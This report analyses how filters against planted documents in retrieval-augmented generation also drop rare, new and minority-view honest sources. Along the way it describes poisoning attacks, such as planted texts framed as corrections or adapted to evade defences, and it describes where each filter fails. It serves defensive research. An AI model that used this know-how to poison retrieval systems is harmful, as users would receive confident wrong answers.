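# How filters against planted documents can suppress rare, new and minority-view sources in retrieval-augmented generation

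## Planted documents, and the filters that remove them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer a question by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own. The model then writes an answer from those results. Companies use RAG to answer questions about their own files, and Microsoft's Bing and Google's AI Overviews use it to answer questions using web pages. The answers can include facts newer than the model's training data, but they can also repeat errors in the documents.

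People plant some of those errors, adding documents to the collection to make the system give a particular wrong answer. Defenders respond with filters that remove retrieved documents that look unusual or conflict with the rest. But a technical page on an obscure subject can also look unusual, and the first report of an event can conflict with earlier documents, so the filters remove some honest documents along with the planted ones.

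### From question to answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", an example from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. A RAG system begins with its collection. Zou and colleagues worked with three, two of Wikipedia text and one of web pages, and the smallest held 2,681,468 texts. Before anyone asks a question, a neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into coordinates of the same kind. The search then gives every text *T* a score against the question *Q*:

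score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *f* encodes questions, *g* encodes texts (the two may be the same encoder), and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores, called the retrieved set. Zou and colleagues used five texts in their main experiments. For the OpenAI question, the retrieved set might be a few news stories, a company profile and a biography. The system then gives the model the question and the retrieved set, with an instruction to answer from the texts, and the model writes "Sam Altman".

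A text enters the retrieved set because its subject matches the question. The score does not measure truth, so a false text about OpenAI's chief executive matches just as well as a true one.

### What planting achieves

A planted document, usually called "poisoned" in the literature, is one that somebody puts into the collection to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. An outsider can plant text by editing Wikipedia or publishing a fake news page that is later added to the collection, and an employee can plant it in a company's private files. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

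Zou and colleagues began this line of work. They took 100 factual questions from each of three collections, had a language model invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on the smallest collection, and to 99% and 91% on the other two, respectively. With nothing planted, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, in the same order. Because the system retrieved only five texts per question, as many as the attacker had planted, the model read almost no honest text. On the smallest collection, 96% of what it read was planted. When Zou and colleagues let the system retrieve more than five texts, honest ones filled the extra places and the attack succeeded less often.

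Later attacks have used fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same limit and obtained the attacker's chosen answer on 61% to 91% of questions. However, it tested small models and searched collections of between 115 and 9,139 honest passages, where a planted text has little competition. The attack's success also depends on the model that writes the answer. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved ten. The attack succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions when Llama-2-13B wrote the answers and on 23% to 40% when GPT-4o did.

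Filters can greatly reduce these rates, at least against attacks their designers anticipated. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) reused the planted texts of Zou and colleagues on the same collection of 2.68 million passages. The attack succeeded on 79% of questions without a defence and on 1% with three layers of defence. When the attacker was allowed to adapt the texts to the defence, the defended system gave the attacker's answer to 62% of questions, slightly more than the 56% for an undefended system in the same test.

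### Two families of filter

Most of the filters in this report drop some of the retrieved documents before the model reads the rest. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the assumption behind many of them, which is that a planted document tends not to fit with the other evidence because an attacker wrote it so that the search would find it. Some filters look for the documents that do not fit, and others look for the largest group of documents that fit together.

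An outlier test removes documents whose measured features lie far from those of the other documents. The features may be a document's length, the position of its embedding, its similarity to the question, or how predictable its wording is to a language model. The test can run without checking what a document claims. If nine pages about OpenAI are ordinary news prose and the tenth is two lines of broken English, the test removes the tenth. Other filters remove documents that are too much alike. Jiao and colleagues found that in 896 of 900 cases the planted documents lay closer to one another than to the legitimate ones, and their filter removes groups that are unusually close together.

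A consensus test favours the answer that most of the retrieved documents support. If seven pages name Sam Altman and three name Tim Cook, the test either drops the three or takes a majority vote, and the answer is Altman either way. The test compares the pages' claims and ignores their style. Both kinds of test compare a document only with other documents, without checking whether its claims are true.

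### A retrieved set of ten

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and named Mira Murati interim chief executive. Suppose someone asked a RAG system that evening who OpenAI's CEO was, and it retrieved ten documents: six older pages naming Altman, one early news report naming Murati, and three planted documents naming Tim Cook. A consensus test would keep the six pages naming Altman and drop the other four. The field's standard terms all apply to this case, but how well the filter appears to have done depends heavily on which term is used.

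Honest majority is the assumption that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. It holds here, where three of the ten are planted. But an honest document is any document that nobody planted, whether or not it is correct, and the six pages for Altman were honest but out of date. A genuine document that was correct when written but no longer is correct is called a superseded document. Planted documents can also determine the answer when they are a minority. Mohanty and colleagues expected the later layers of their defence to recover the correct answer as long as planted documents stayed below half. The measured limit was about 21% on one collection, and 25% and 56% on two others. With two planted documents among five, the attack succeeded on 42% of questions. A plausible reason is that many honest pages in a retrieved set do not answer the question, so a few planted pages that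 agree with each other can outnumber the pages that do.

The false removal rate is the share of honest documents that a filter removes. In the example it is one in seven, or 14%. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran published filters on four collections and measured rates from 0.3% to 42%, depending on the filter. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 did not report this rate for the setting the defence would use in practice.

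Those evaluations commonly report the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. By this measure the filter succeeded in November 2023, because the system answered "Sam Altman" instead of the attacker's "Tim Cook", although that answer was also wrong. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, object to relying on this number alone and propose running each question four times, with and without planted text and with and without the filter. In one of their tests, with a single planted text per question, an adapted version of the filter TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, which left the total at 60 out of 100. When they read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions; in the other 14, the model had mentioned the attacker's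 answer to question or reject it. The filter therefore helped on balance, but it also caused some harm that wasn't visible in the total.

Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly with the filter on and no planted documents. If three more old profiles of Altman replaced the three planted pages in the example, the consensus test would still drop the report about Murati. The wrong answer would lower clean accuracy, provided the answer key was up to date. Jiao and colleagues measured 90% clean accuracy on unmodified collections. When they added honest passages that paraphrased one another, the filter mistook them for a coordinated group, the false removal rate reached 35.6%, and accuracy fell to 72%.

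Coverage is the share of correct and relevant information in the collection that can still reach the generated answer after filtering. Only one of the ten pages held the current answer to the question, and the filter removed it, so coverage of that answer fell to zero while the false removal rate was 14%. The false removal rate counts every wrongly removed page equally, whether it is a duplicate or the only source of a fact. It would have been the same if the filter had dropped one of the six pages about Altman instead, but the current answer would still have been available.

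### Rare, new and minority-view documents

Three kinds of honest document are especially likely to resemble planted ones, and the reasons differ.

A rare document contains information that few other pages record. For example, someone might ask what a fault code means on a boiler that went out of production twenty years ago. One retrieved page is a scan of the service manual, full of part numbers and abbreviations, and the other nine give general advice about boilers. None of the nine contradicts the manual, but none confirms it either, and its text looks nothing like theirs.

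A new document contains something that other pages do not record yet, such as the early report about Murati or any correction on the day it appears. The other pages do conflict with a new document, until they catch up or the news changes again. Altman was back in his post within two weeks, and by then the report about Murati was outdated too. Several attacks also present the planted claim as a correction or an update, as Kumar and Sahaym point out, so they have the same form as an honest correction.

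A minority-view document conflicts with what most pages say, and the disagreement may not resolve with time. In the early 1980s, most medical texts blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused them. Marshall and Warren were right, and they received a Nobel Prize in 2005, but for years a majority vote among documents would have rejected their claim. Many minority views are wrong, and a filter that removes those improves the answer. Questions of taste or politics may have no correct answer. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks on questions of opinion, and on questions with several legitimate answers, from the scope of its defence.

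### Unusual, false and planted

Both families of filter measure how unusual a document is, while the defender wants to know whether somebody planted it and the user mostly wants to know whether it is true. A document can easily have one of these properties without the others. The boiler manual is unusual, but it is accurate and nobody planted it. The story that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school is false, but it has circulated so widely that a page repeating it is not unusual and probably wasn't planted.

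A planted document may not be unusual in any way that a given test measures. Kumar and Sahaym ran a test for improbable wording on the texts that Zou and colleagues had planted in the smallest collection, and it missed every one. The same test missed only 6% of the planted texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated themselves for a medical collection, so a good score on one set of planted texts is weak evidence of how well a test will do on another.

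Filter designers know that filters can also mistake honest documents for planted ones. Kumar and colleagues' filter removes the document whose absence would most change the model's answer. They report that it can wrongly remove honest passages that are opinionated, unlike the material around them, or the only source of a fact that settles the question. They also say it can remove the most informative passage when a question is ambiguous. In their heaviest test, with 30% planting, the share of questions for which the right document was among the five retrieved fell from 31.8% to 27.4% when the filter was on.

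## How outlier tests score a document

The designer of an outlier test chooses what to measure about each document and how far from the norm a document can be before the filter removes it. These choices largely determine which honest documents the system loses. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives every formula of its filter and proves a theorem about when the filter works, so readers can follow a document through it from start to finish.

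### From document to distance

Besides the model that writes the answer, RAGSentinel uses a surrogate encoder, a separate network that only helps with filtering. Quan and colleagues mostly used BGE-M3, which anyone can download.

The filter first gives the encoder the question alone, with an instruction to answer it, and records the encoder's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at the point where an answer would begin. It then repeats this once for every retrieved document, each time adding that document as context. A subtraction gives the document's shift:

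shift of document *i* = hidden state with document *i* − hidden state with the question alone

Two pages that point to "Sam Altman" should produce similar shifts, and a page that points to "Tim Cook" should produce a different one.

The filter then keeps only the coordinates that respond strongly to at least one document, which left between 189 and 318 coordinates in three worked examples. It also shortens any unusually long shift so that no single document can skew the results towards itself.

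All the documents are about the same subject, so their shifts have a large part in common. The filter removes this shared topic direction by subtracting the average shift from each one. The remainder, which Quan and colleagues call the residual, shows how a document differs from the rest of the retrieved set.

Next the filter measures from a centre, the geometric median, which is the point whose total distance to all the residuals is smallest. It stays near the majority as long as fewer than half of the points lie far away. An ordinary average would be useless here, because the subtraction has just made the average of the residuals zero.

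Each document then gets two distances. One compares the direction of its residual *z* with the direction of the centre *c*:

distance to centre = 1 − cos(*z*, *c*)

The first distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The second is the average distance, calculated in the same way, from the document to its nearest neighbours. In a retrieved set of ten the filter uses four neighbours, so a document needs to belong to a group of about five to do well. The final score is a weighted average of the two distances, with more weight on whichever varies more across the set.

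The cut-off also comes from the retrieved set. The filter finds the smallest radius that covers at least half of the documents and multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 2. The factor is larger when the scores are close together. The filter drops every document outside the resulting radius, then sorts the rest by score and passes on only the closest half of the original set.

### A correction among four old pages

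Suppose the system retrieves five documents, four that repeat an old fact and a fifth that accurately corrects it. Real shifts have hundreds of coordinates, but this example uses two. Each old page has the shift (1, 0), and the correction has the shift (0, 1). All five shifts have length 1, so the filter shortens none of them, and it keeps both coordinates.

average shift = (0.8, 0.2)

residual of each old page = (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.2)

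residual of the correction = (0, 1) − (0.8, 0.2) = (−0.8, 0.8)

The four old pages all sit at the geometric median, (0.2, −0.2), so their distance from the centre is 0. The correction's residual points in the opposite direction, so its cosine is −1 and its distance is 2, the greatest possible. Its nearest neighbours are old pages, also at distance 2, so its final score is 2 whatever the weights. The radius is the third-smallest of the five scores (half of five, rounded up), which is 0, so the correction falls outside it. The filter passes on only three documents, so it also drops one of the old pages, and the model receives the old fact three times.

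The scores did not depend on whether the pages were accurate. If the four pages had been right and the fifth had been planted, the scores would have been the same, and removing the fifth would have been correct.

The size of the disagreement doesn't matter here either. If the correction's shift were (0.9, 0.1), much closer to the old pages, its distance would still be 2, because subtracting the average always leaves two uniform groups on opposite sides of it. A second correction wouldn't help, because the filter would still keep the three old pages over the two corrections. Real documents are never this uniform, so their distances are less extreme, but the filter still favours whatever the largest group has in common.

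### Half of the set goes, attack or no attack

RAGSentinel keeps at most half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, so it removes five out of ten even when none are planted, a false removal rate of 50%. If one of the ten is planted, it removes at least four of the nine legitimate ones.

Quan and colleagues report false removal rates of only 1% to 6% under attack. They counted a document as removed if it lay outside the radius, but not if it lay inside the radius and missed the final five, although the model never read it in either case. In each of their three worked examples, the system retrieved two planted documents and eight honest ones, and the model received five of the eight.

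Most of the honest pages removed in those examples were no use anyway. One was about a Gauguin painting and another was a list of questions without answers. The best argument for removing so many pages is that many retrieved pages add little, although clean accuracy in the tests fell by 0 to 15 percentage points. But the score doesn't measure usefulness. For a question about which station broadcast an episode of *Will & Grace*, the page closest to the centre described an educational video about teenage love, and the page that named the station came third.

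The examples also raise doubts about how reliably the scores separate planted documents from honest ones. In the third example, about the age for withdrawing money from an American retirement account, one planted document scored 1.838 while two honest lists of questions scored 1.919 and 1.954, although Quan and colleagues write that the planted documents consistently received the highest distances. The printed scores reach 3.958, but the published formula cannot give more than 2, so the examples must use a different formula or scale.

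### What the guarantee assumes

If the theorem's conditions hold, the filter keeps exactly half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, and all of them are honest. The theorem does not guarantee that any of them contains the correct answer.

An outlier test needs most of the documents in a set to be honest, but an honest majority is far from sufficient. When Quan and colleagues planted four documents in a set of ten, the system still gave the attacker's answer to an average of 36% of questions across three collections.

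The theorem also assumes that honest documents lie close together. It puts a ceiling, Δ, on the distance between the residuals of any two of them:

1 − cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≤ Δ for every pair of honest documents *i* and *j*

The "every pair" condition excludes the rare page and the early correction. A single unusual honest document raises Δ for the whole set. In the five-page example, the correction is honest and lies at distance 2 from the others, so Δ has to be 2.

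Planted documents, by contrast, must lie far from honest ones, at a distance of at least γ:

1 − cos(*z*ⱼ, *z*ᵢ) ≥ γ for every planted document *j* and honest document *i*

The theorem requires γ to be greater than Δ, which is impossible when Δ is 2 because no distance exceeds 2. It therefore guarantees protection against planted documents only in retrieved sets where no honest document stands out.

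A further condition limits how far apart the honest documents can be. The average honest residual must be longer than *k*/(*k* − 2*k*′) times the widest gap between any two honest residuals, where *k* is the size of the retrieved set and *k*′ is the number of planted documents. With one planted document in ten, the multiplier is 1.25. Subtracting the average shift leaves the average honest residual a tenth as long as *D*, the distance between the planted document's shift and the average honest shift. The widest gap between honest documents therefore has to be less than 0.1*D* / 1.25, or 8% of *D*. A boiler manual among general advice pages is unlikely to meet that condition. When nobody has planted anything, the average honest residual is zero and the condition fails, but the promise to exclude planted documents is trivially true because there are none.

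Quan and colleagues assume that planted documents are separated from honest ones in the encoder's hidden states. In a remark on the theorem, they say this assumption describes when they expect the filter to succeed, and they do not claim that every factually wrong document must stand apart. Their introduction is less cautious, stating that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that rewording cannot erase. They do not give a similar caveat about honest documents that lie far from the others.

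The filter can still work when the theorem's conditions fail. In the worked examples, the retrieved sets were full of stray pages, yet the system gave the right answer each time. With the language model Mistral-7B and one planted document in ten, the filter cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack from 34–60% of questions to 4–9%. These results are good evidence about attacks on ordinary factual questions, but weak evidence about questions whose answer lies in one unusual page.

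Quan and colleagues warn that a filtering error can give the user a confident wrong answer with no visible sign of failure. They say the risk is greater for people who ask in languages with few digital resources, because the residuals for their questions may be less orderly.

### Documents that are too much alike

RAGSentinel's designers expect a planted document to be the odd one out. A filter that looks for close groups removes different honest documents.

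The first stage of the defence in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on the similarity between texts planted for the same question. It uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups, and treats the tighter group as suspect. To avoid removing legitimate documents grouped with a single planted one, it also measures how much wording the group's members share, using a score called ROUGE-L, and keeps the group if the overlap is low.

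Syndicated copies are the honest documents most at risk of removal. Newspapers print the same agency story almost word for word, and dozens of sites repost companies' press releases. The copies have nearly identical embeddings, so they form a tight group, and the ROUGE-L check does not protect them because they share nearly all their wording. On the evening OpenAI dismissed Altman, RAGSentinel would probably have removed the one early report naming Murati. A day later, when many news sites carried the same agency story, TrustRAG's first stage might have removed all the copies.

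Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that without the wording check, clean documents can be "filtered by mistake" when only a fifth of the set is planted. Their limitations section, however, mentions only that the system is limited to text. Jiao and colleagues, who also remove close groups, did test honest documents that paraphrase one another and found the heavy losses described earlier.

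A filter that looks for groups also misses documents planted alone. In a test on one collection, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, the attack success rate after TrustRAG's first stage was 50% when a fifth of the retrieved documents were planted and 2% when two-fifths were. TrustRAG leaves single planted documents to a second stage, in which the model compares the retrieved documents with what it learned in training.

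RAGDefender, the filter in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), also assumes that planted passages form dense clusters. It first estimates the number of planted passages. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the retrieved set into two clusters and finds the set's most important terms with a standard measure that favors words frequent in a passage but less common across the set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these terms, its estimate is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. It then removes that many passages, starting with those most similar to one another.

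A cluster contains at least one passage, so the estimate can never be zero. The filter therefore removes something from every retrieved set for such questions, even if nobody has attacked it. It can also remove most of the set. After a good search, most honest pages may well share the important terms, because they answer the same question. If seven pages about OpenAI fall into one cluster and three into the other, and more than five contain most of the terms, the filter marks seven for removal. Kim and colleagues say that switching between clusters makes the filter flexible, since planted passages may be a minority or a majority, and they tested cases with four planted passages for every honest one.

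The boiler manual would probably do better under this filter than under RAGSentinel. The nine pages of general advice resemble one another more than they resemble the manual, so this filter would remove them first.

For questions that require several passages to answer, RAGDefender doesn't use clusters, but instead calculates each passage's average and median similarity to the others and counts the passages for which both figures are higher than those for the whole set. This method is based on the assumption that honest passages will be more scattered because they cover different parts of the answer. However, several honest passages about the same part could easily exceed both figures too.

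### The page the answer depends on

Outlier tests can also detect a planted document by its influence on the answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, measure this influence with attention weights, the numbers in a language model that govern how much each input word contributes to each word it writes. Their Attention-Variance Filter adds up the attention weights linking the answer to each retrieved passage, and expresses the sum as a percentage of the total for all retrieved passages. One version counts only the five or ten word fragments in each passage that receive the most attention, so that long passages gain no advantage from their length.

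The filter then calculates the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and recalculates. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the defender expects an attacker to have planted. In the main tests, the threshold was 26.2 and the defender expected one planted passage in ten. If nine of ten passages share the attention equally, the variance crosses that threshold when the tenth receives about 25% of the total.

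This filter does the most harm when only one page contains the answer. In the boiler example, the model's attention concentrates on the service manual as it generates the answer, so the filter removes the manual. The manual is the only honest document removed, but the answer depends on it.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that the passages in an honest retrieved set are relevant to both the question and the answer, and that attention is roughly even across them. This is often untrue. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the answer. Choudhary and colleagues' own results also show that attention can be uneven across honest sets. They compared pairs of retrieved sets, one clean and one with a planted passage that had changed the answer, and labelled the set with the higher variance in attention as corrupted. They were right 83% of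 the time on average. In the other pairs, attention was at least as uneven across the clean set as across the corrupted one.

They set the threshold at the average variance of clean sets plus one standard deviation, accepting that some clean sets would exceed it and lose honest passages. They reasoned that missing a planted passage is worse than removing an honest one, because losing a few honest passages rarely changes the answer if most of the remaining content is clean. This holds when several pages contain the answer, but not for the manual.

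### Pages full of the question's words

FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scores each text separately. An attacker's text tends to be packed with words from both the question and the chosen answer. A small language model reads the question and one retrieved text and produces a provisional answer. The filter then calculates what Edemacu and colleagues call frequency density:

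frequency density = occurrences in the text of words that match the question or the provisional answer / number of different words in the text

Words match if they are close enough in meaning, so synonyms count. By default, the filter removes every text that scores 0.2 or more.

A short, honest answer can also score high enough to be removed. The sentence "Mira Murati is the interim CEO of OpenAI", retrieved for the question about OpenAI's chief executive, has eight different words. If only the names and the title count as matches, four of the eight match, and the density is 0.5, well above the cut-off. A long profile of OpenAI, with 300 different words and 30 occurrences of the same four, scores 0.1 and is kept. Brief news alerts, dictionary entries, FAQ entries and one-line corrections are all at risk, and the risk grows as they become more concise.

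Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with a single threshold may occasionally remove legitimate texts with strong signals related to the question. They give the misclassification of clean texts as the main reason their methods are less accurate than a system without planted texts. They also found that planted and clean texts differed less in collections with shorter passages.

Their tests on a collection of web passages, with GPT-4 writing the answers, show the effect of the cut-off. Each retrieved set held four texts, two of them planted, and the filter passed on at most two of the four.

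| Cut-off | Planted share of texts passed on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 28.0% |

At the strictest cut-off, almost no planted text got through, but the system answered fewer questions correctly than at 0.2 or 0.3 because the filter also removed genuine texts that contained the answers. The best cut-off depends on how much of the retrieved text is planted. In these tests, half of every retrieved set was planted, but a defender would not normally know the proportion.

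A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single cut-off with a small classifier. It combines frequency density with three other measurements, including how predictable the wording is, and learns from examples labelled as planted or clean. Edemacu and colleagues report that it misclassifies fewer honest texts. They tested it only against the attack of Zou and colleagues, after training it on planted examples of the same kind, so how it treats honest pages unlike the clean examples remains largely untested.

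## How consensus tests choose between documents that disagree

Consensus tests differ in how much support an answer needs. Some require several pages to give the same answer. Others accept an answer found on only one page, as long as it does not contradict the largest group of agreeing pages.

### Counting answers from separate pages

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, where a single planted page can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoids this by giving the model one document at a time.

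In the first version, the model answers the question once per document and replies "I don't know" if the document contains nothing relevant. The system sets those replies aside, extracts keywords and key phrases from the rest, and counts how many replies contain each one. Repeats within a reply don't count, so a single document can add only one to any count. The system drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold. The model then writes the answer from the question and the remaining keywords, listed alphabetically, without seeing the documents.

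For short answers, the threshold is:

threshold = the smaller of 0.2 × *n* and 3

Here *n* is the number of documents that produced an answer. If *n* is five or less, an answer found in a single document survives. If *n* is six to ten, an answer must appear in at least two documents, and if *n* is more than ten, it must appear in at least three.

On the evening of Altman's dismissal, all ten retrieved pages name a chief executive, so *n* is 10 and the threshold is 2. "Sam Altman" has six votes, "Tim Cook" has three and "Mira Murati" has one. The system drops Murati and passes the other two names to the model without their vote counts. The model would probably choose Altman, because its training data names him as chief executive.

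The boiler manual may do better here than under an outlier test. If the model replies "I don't know" to all nine pages of general advice, *n* is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so the manual's explanation of the fault code passes with one vote. But if the model guesses from five of the nine pages, *n* is 6, and the manual's explanation needs support from a second page.

RobustRAG can also give the model documents in small groups instead of one at a time. Ten documents in groups of three make four groups, which lowers the threshold to 0.8, so an answer that appears in only one group can pass. But a planted page can then also corrupt the reply for two honest pages grouped with it. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, larger groups generally raised accuracy when nothing was planted and lowered the accuracy they could guarantee under attack.

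The system counts keywords because whole answers are hard to compare. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings treats them as different. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect of this in a system that stores an AI agent's memories and retrieves them later. With one false entry among eleven, the memory system answered each question five times from random samples of the entries and took a vote. When the vote compared exact wording, the false answer won in 93% of 15 scenarios, because the honest replies differed in wording and split their votes while the false ones matched. When the model that wrote the replies labelled each one correct, malicious or neither, and the vote counted those labels, the false answer won in 13% of scenarios. That was a single run, and the figure was 38% over 450 trials. The labels are also hard to assign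 without already knowing the answer, but a vote on exact wording would favour honest pages that copy one another over honest pages written independently.

### Merging pages word by word

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG has a second version for long answers that merges the documents while the model writes. The model predicts the next word or word fragment separately from each document, giving every candidate a probability. The system adds up the probabilities and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the name each page supports, the totals across the ten pages are 5.4 for "Sam", 2.7 for "Tim" and 0.9 for "Mira".

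For long answers, the top word must also lead by more than a margin, which Xiang and colleagues set at 1 or 4. Otherwise, the system uses the word the model would have written with no documents. This makes the text more stable under attack, because nobody can plant anything in a prompt that contains no documents. But one page can add at most 1 to a word's total, so a detail found on only one page cannot lead by more than 1 unless other pages also make the same word likely. Without that support, the system relies on the model's training data, which in a biography could replace a recent or little-known fact with an older or more common one.

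### What the certificate covers

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that planted text in a limited number of documents cannot push answer quality below a calculated level. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with one vote per document. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the number of documents an attacker can plant, the attacker cannot change the result. For instance, if seven pages name Altman, three other pages cannot outvote them.

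The proof holds whatever those three pages contain, true or false, so three accurate reports naming Murati cannot change the answer either. Any voting rule with this guarantee against a few planted documents also prevents the same number of honest corrections from overturning the answer.

The certificate for keywords sorts them by how many honest documents support them. Suppose one of the ten documents is planted, all ten produce an answer and the threshold is 2. A keyword always survives if at least two honest documents support it, and never survives if none do, because the planted document can add only one vote. A keyword with one honest vote survives only if the planted document repeats it. To calculate the certificate, the system has the model answer from every possible combination of surviving keywords and takes the worst result.

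With one planted document in ten, Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, could guarantee correct answers to 26% to 38% of short-answer questions and about 70% of multiple-choice questions. With five in ten, it could guarantee none. These are worst-case figures, and RobustRAG did much better against known attacks. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 37% to 80% of short-answer questions without RobustRAG and on 3% to 15% with it.

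Calculating these figures requires knowing the correct answers. For a new question, an operator could at most learn that the system's answer is stable, and it could still be out of date.

Xiang and colleagues also restrict the questions they try to protect, arguing that the task makes sense only when useful honest documents outnumber planted ones. Otherwise, even a person could not work out the answer from the documents alone. A question that only one page answers therefore falls outside the guarantee once anyone plants a single document. They also ignore publication dates and search rankings, because attackers can manipulate both. That is reasonable for security, but it gives a report published an hour ago no more weight than a profile from three years earlier.

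### Looking for the largest consistent group

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also have the model answer from each document separately and discard the "I don't know" replies. A natural language inference model then classifies each pair of remaining answers by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The system marks two documents as contradictory if this model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that their answers contradict each other.

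The system then looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. With up to about 20 documents, a computer can check every possible set in milliseconds. If several sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. It passes the full text of the chosen documents, not just a list of keywords, to the model that writes the answer.

For the question about OpenAI, the largest consistent set is the six pages naming Altman, and the system drops Murati again. The boiler manual, however, is more likely to be kept than under RobustRAG. If the general pages produce vague answers about water pressure or servicing, these probably do not contradict the manual's explanation of the code, and all ten pages can stay. The manual needs no second page to confirm it. This kind of test is therefore less likely to drop a rare document than to drop a correction,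 which contradicts the pages it corrects.

The theory behind ReliabilityRAG does not account for honest documents that correct others. One theorem states that if the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are planted, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents. The proof assumes that honest documents never contradict one another. A second theorem allows for an imperfect checker, but it applies only to large retrieved sets with at most a fifth of the documents planted, and it limits how often the checker may find a contradiction between two honest answers. For eight honest documents, the limit is about 6%. A real disagreement between honest documents counts towards that limit as a checker error. The proof also treats these errors as independent, although a single correction can contradict every older document at once.

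### What search rank does to an obscure page

With ten documents, rank only breaks ties, but a tie-break can still remove an obscure page. Suppose the boiler manual is ninth in the search results and contradicts a mistaken forum post in second place, while the other eight pages are compatible with both. The two largest compatible sets each have nine pages, one with the forum post and the other with the manual. The system chooses the set with the forum post because the post ranks higher than the manual.

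Rank matters much more in the version for larger retrieved sets. Shen and colleagues retrieved 50 documents and gave each one 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The system drew two documents at random according to these weights, had the model answer from that pair, and repeated this 20 times. It then ran the consistency test on the 20 answers. Over those 40 draws, the first document has a 99% chance of being drawn at least once, compared with 28% for the 25th and 2% for the 50th. The model therefore usually never reads the lowest-ranked documents, so they can't affect the test.

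Shen and colleagues found that a planted document ranked first was part of the final selection for 61.4% of questions, compared with 12.3% for one ranked 25th and 0.8% for one ranked 50th. They present this as protection, because it is harder to get a planted page to the top of a search engine's results than near the bottom. But the weights depend only on position, so an honest page ranked 50th is just as unlikely to be drawn.

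The argument for using rank is that search engines have spent more than two decades defending their top results against manipulation, and that higher-ranked results are generally better. The experiments by Shen and colleagues do not really test this. Because the search snippets were often cut short, the researchers reordered them with a separate model that scores relevance to the question, so rank in their tests measured how well a snippet matched the question. They also chose the planted document's position themselves.

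Their data also show that few pages may be available to form a majority. On average, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the collection. For the tests with several planted documents, they replaced pages that lacked the answer with paraphrases of pages that had it. This made the effect of planting easier to measure, but it removed the questions that only one page could answer, so those tests don't cover rare documents.

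### When a majority is likely to be right

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when there are two possible answers, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent. If all voters are also equally reliable, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and the chance that it is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

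If nine pages are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of the chances that five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 5 to 9

C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pages from nine. The result depends heavily on the premises:

| Nine pages | Chance that the majority is right |
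|---|---|
| All independent, each right with probability 0.7 | 0.90 |
| All independent, each right with probability 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Three copies of one page and six independent pages, all at 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Five copies of one page and four independent pages, all at 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Nine copies of one page, at 0.7 | 0.70 |

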